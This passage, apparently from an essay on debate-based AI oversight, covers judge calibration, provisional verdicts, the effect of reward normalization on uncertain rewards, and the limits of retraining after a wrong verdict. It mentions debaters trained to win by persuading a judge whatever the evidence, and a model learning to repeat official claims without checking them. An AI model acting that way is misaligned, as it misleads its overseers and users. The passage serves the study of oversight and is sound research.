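Assigning debaters opposite sides may also move a judge's estimate towards 50% when the evidence strongly favors one side, if the judge hears equally fluent arguments for and against the claim. If developers train debaters to win on claims that the evidence can't settle, they will mostly reward skill at persuading that particular judge. The judge should therefore be able to answer "not enough evidence", and training should not count such a debate as a win for either side.

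### Provisional verdicts

An overseer that must judge a claim before the dispute is settled can still make its verdict easy to revise. It should record the claim, the reference time, the evidence date, the probability it assigned, the documents it relied on, the arguments that decided the case and the finding that would reverse the verdict. It should also keep the losing side's best argument, since later evidence may support it.

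With such records, when a document is retracted or a guideline is replaced, the overseer can find every verdict that relied on it and re-judge only those. This search would miss verdicts affected by a study that supports a new line of argument, because those verdicts cite nothing connected to the study. The overseer should therefore also review important verdicts on a schedule, more often in fields where evidence changes quickly.

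When an overseer judges a claim a second time, it should not see its first verdict. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that a judge who sees an answer tends to move towards it, and an overseer that reads its own old conclusion may do the same. Developers should also run the new debate with the arguments in both orders. If the verdict changes although the evidence hasn't, it is unstable, and they should lower their confidence in both versions.

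An overseer can record its uncertainty as a probability and still train a model as if it were certain. Suppose it gives a disputed claim a 55% chance of being true, and rewards each of ten answers that assert the claim with 0.55 and each of ten that deny it with 0.45. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Software that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation therefore gives the answers that assert the claim an advantage of +1 and those that deny it −1. An overseer certain that the claim is true would give rewards of 1 and 0, which have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, and so produce the same advantages.

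Leaving out the division makes the push a tenth as strong, but enough training would still teach the model always to assert the claim. Developers would do better to ask the model for a probability and reward it for how close it comes to the overseer's 55%. They can also leave the question out of training until the evidence improves.

### What re-judging can't undo

Correcting a stored verdict takes one new entry, but correcting a model that has already learned from it is much harder, because training has spread the verdict's effect across many weights, along with the effects of thousands of other rewards.

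The cleanest remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the wrong verdict, correct the reward and repeat the training. Developers can do this only if they kept the copy, the training data and a record of the verdicts used at each step. The longer they take to discover the error, the more training they have to repeat, so they will probably do this only for serious mistakes.

Developers could instead train the current model further with the corrected verdict. This may change its answer to the original question but leave related answers unchanged, as happened when Paul and colleagues tried to remove retracted claims from models. A model rewarded for confidently denying that a virus was airborne could also have learned to repeat official statements without checking them, and correcting its view of that one virus might not change this habit. Developers should test the model on other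 claims where an authority was more confident than the evidence allowed.

Some effects are outside the model. Other developers may have trained on its answers, and users may have acted on them. If the overseer approved the release of a model whose weights anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, even if the verdict later changes.

The overseer should therefore demand more certainty before an irreversible approval than before a single reward. Under the rule for when to give a verdict, an overseer that gains 1 point for a correct approval, loses 99 for a wrong one and loses nothing by waiting should be 99% sure before it approves. A debate about an unsettled claim rarely justifies that much confidence. When it doesn't, the overseer can refuse, or approve something smaller, such as a trial with a few users on servers that the developer can shut down.
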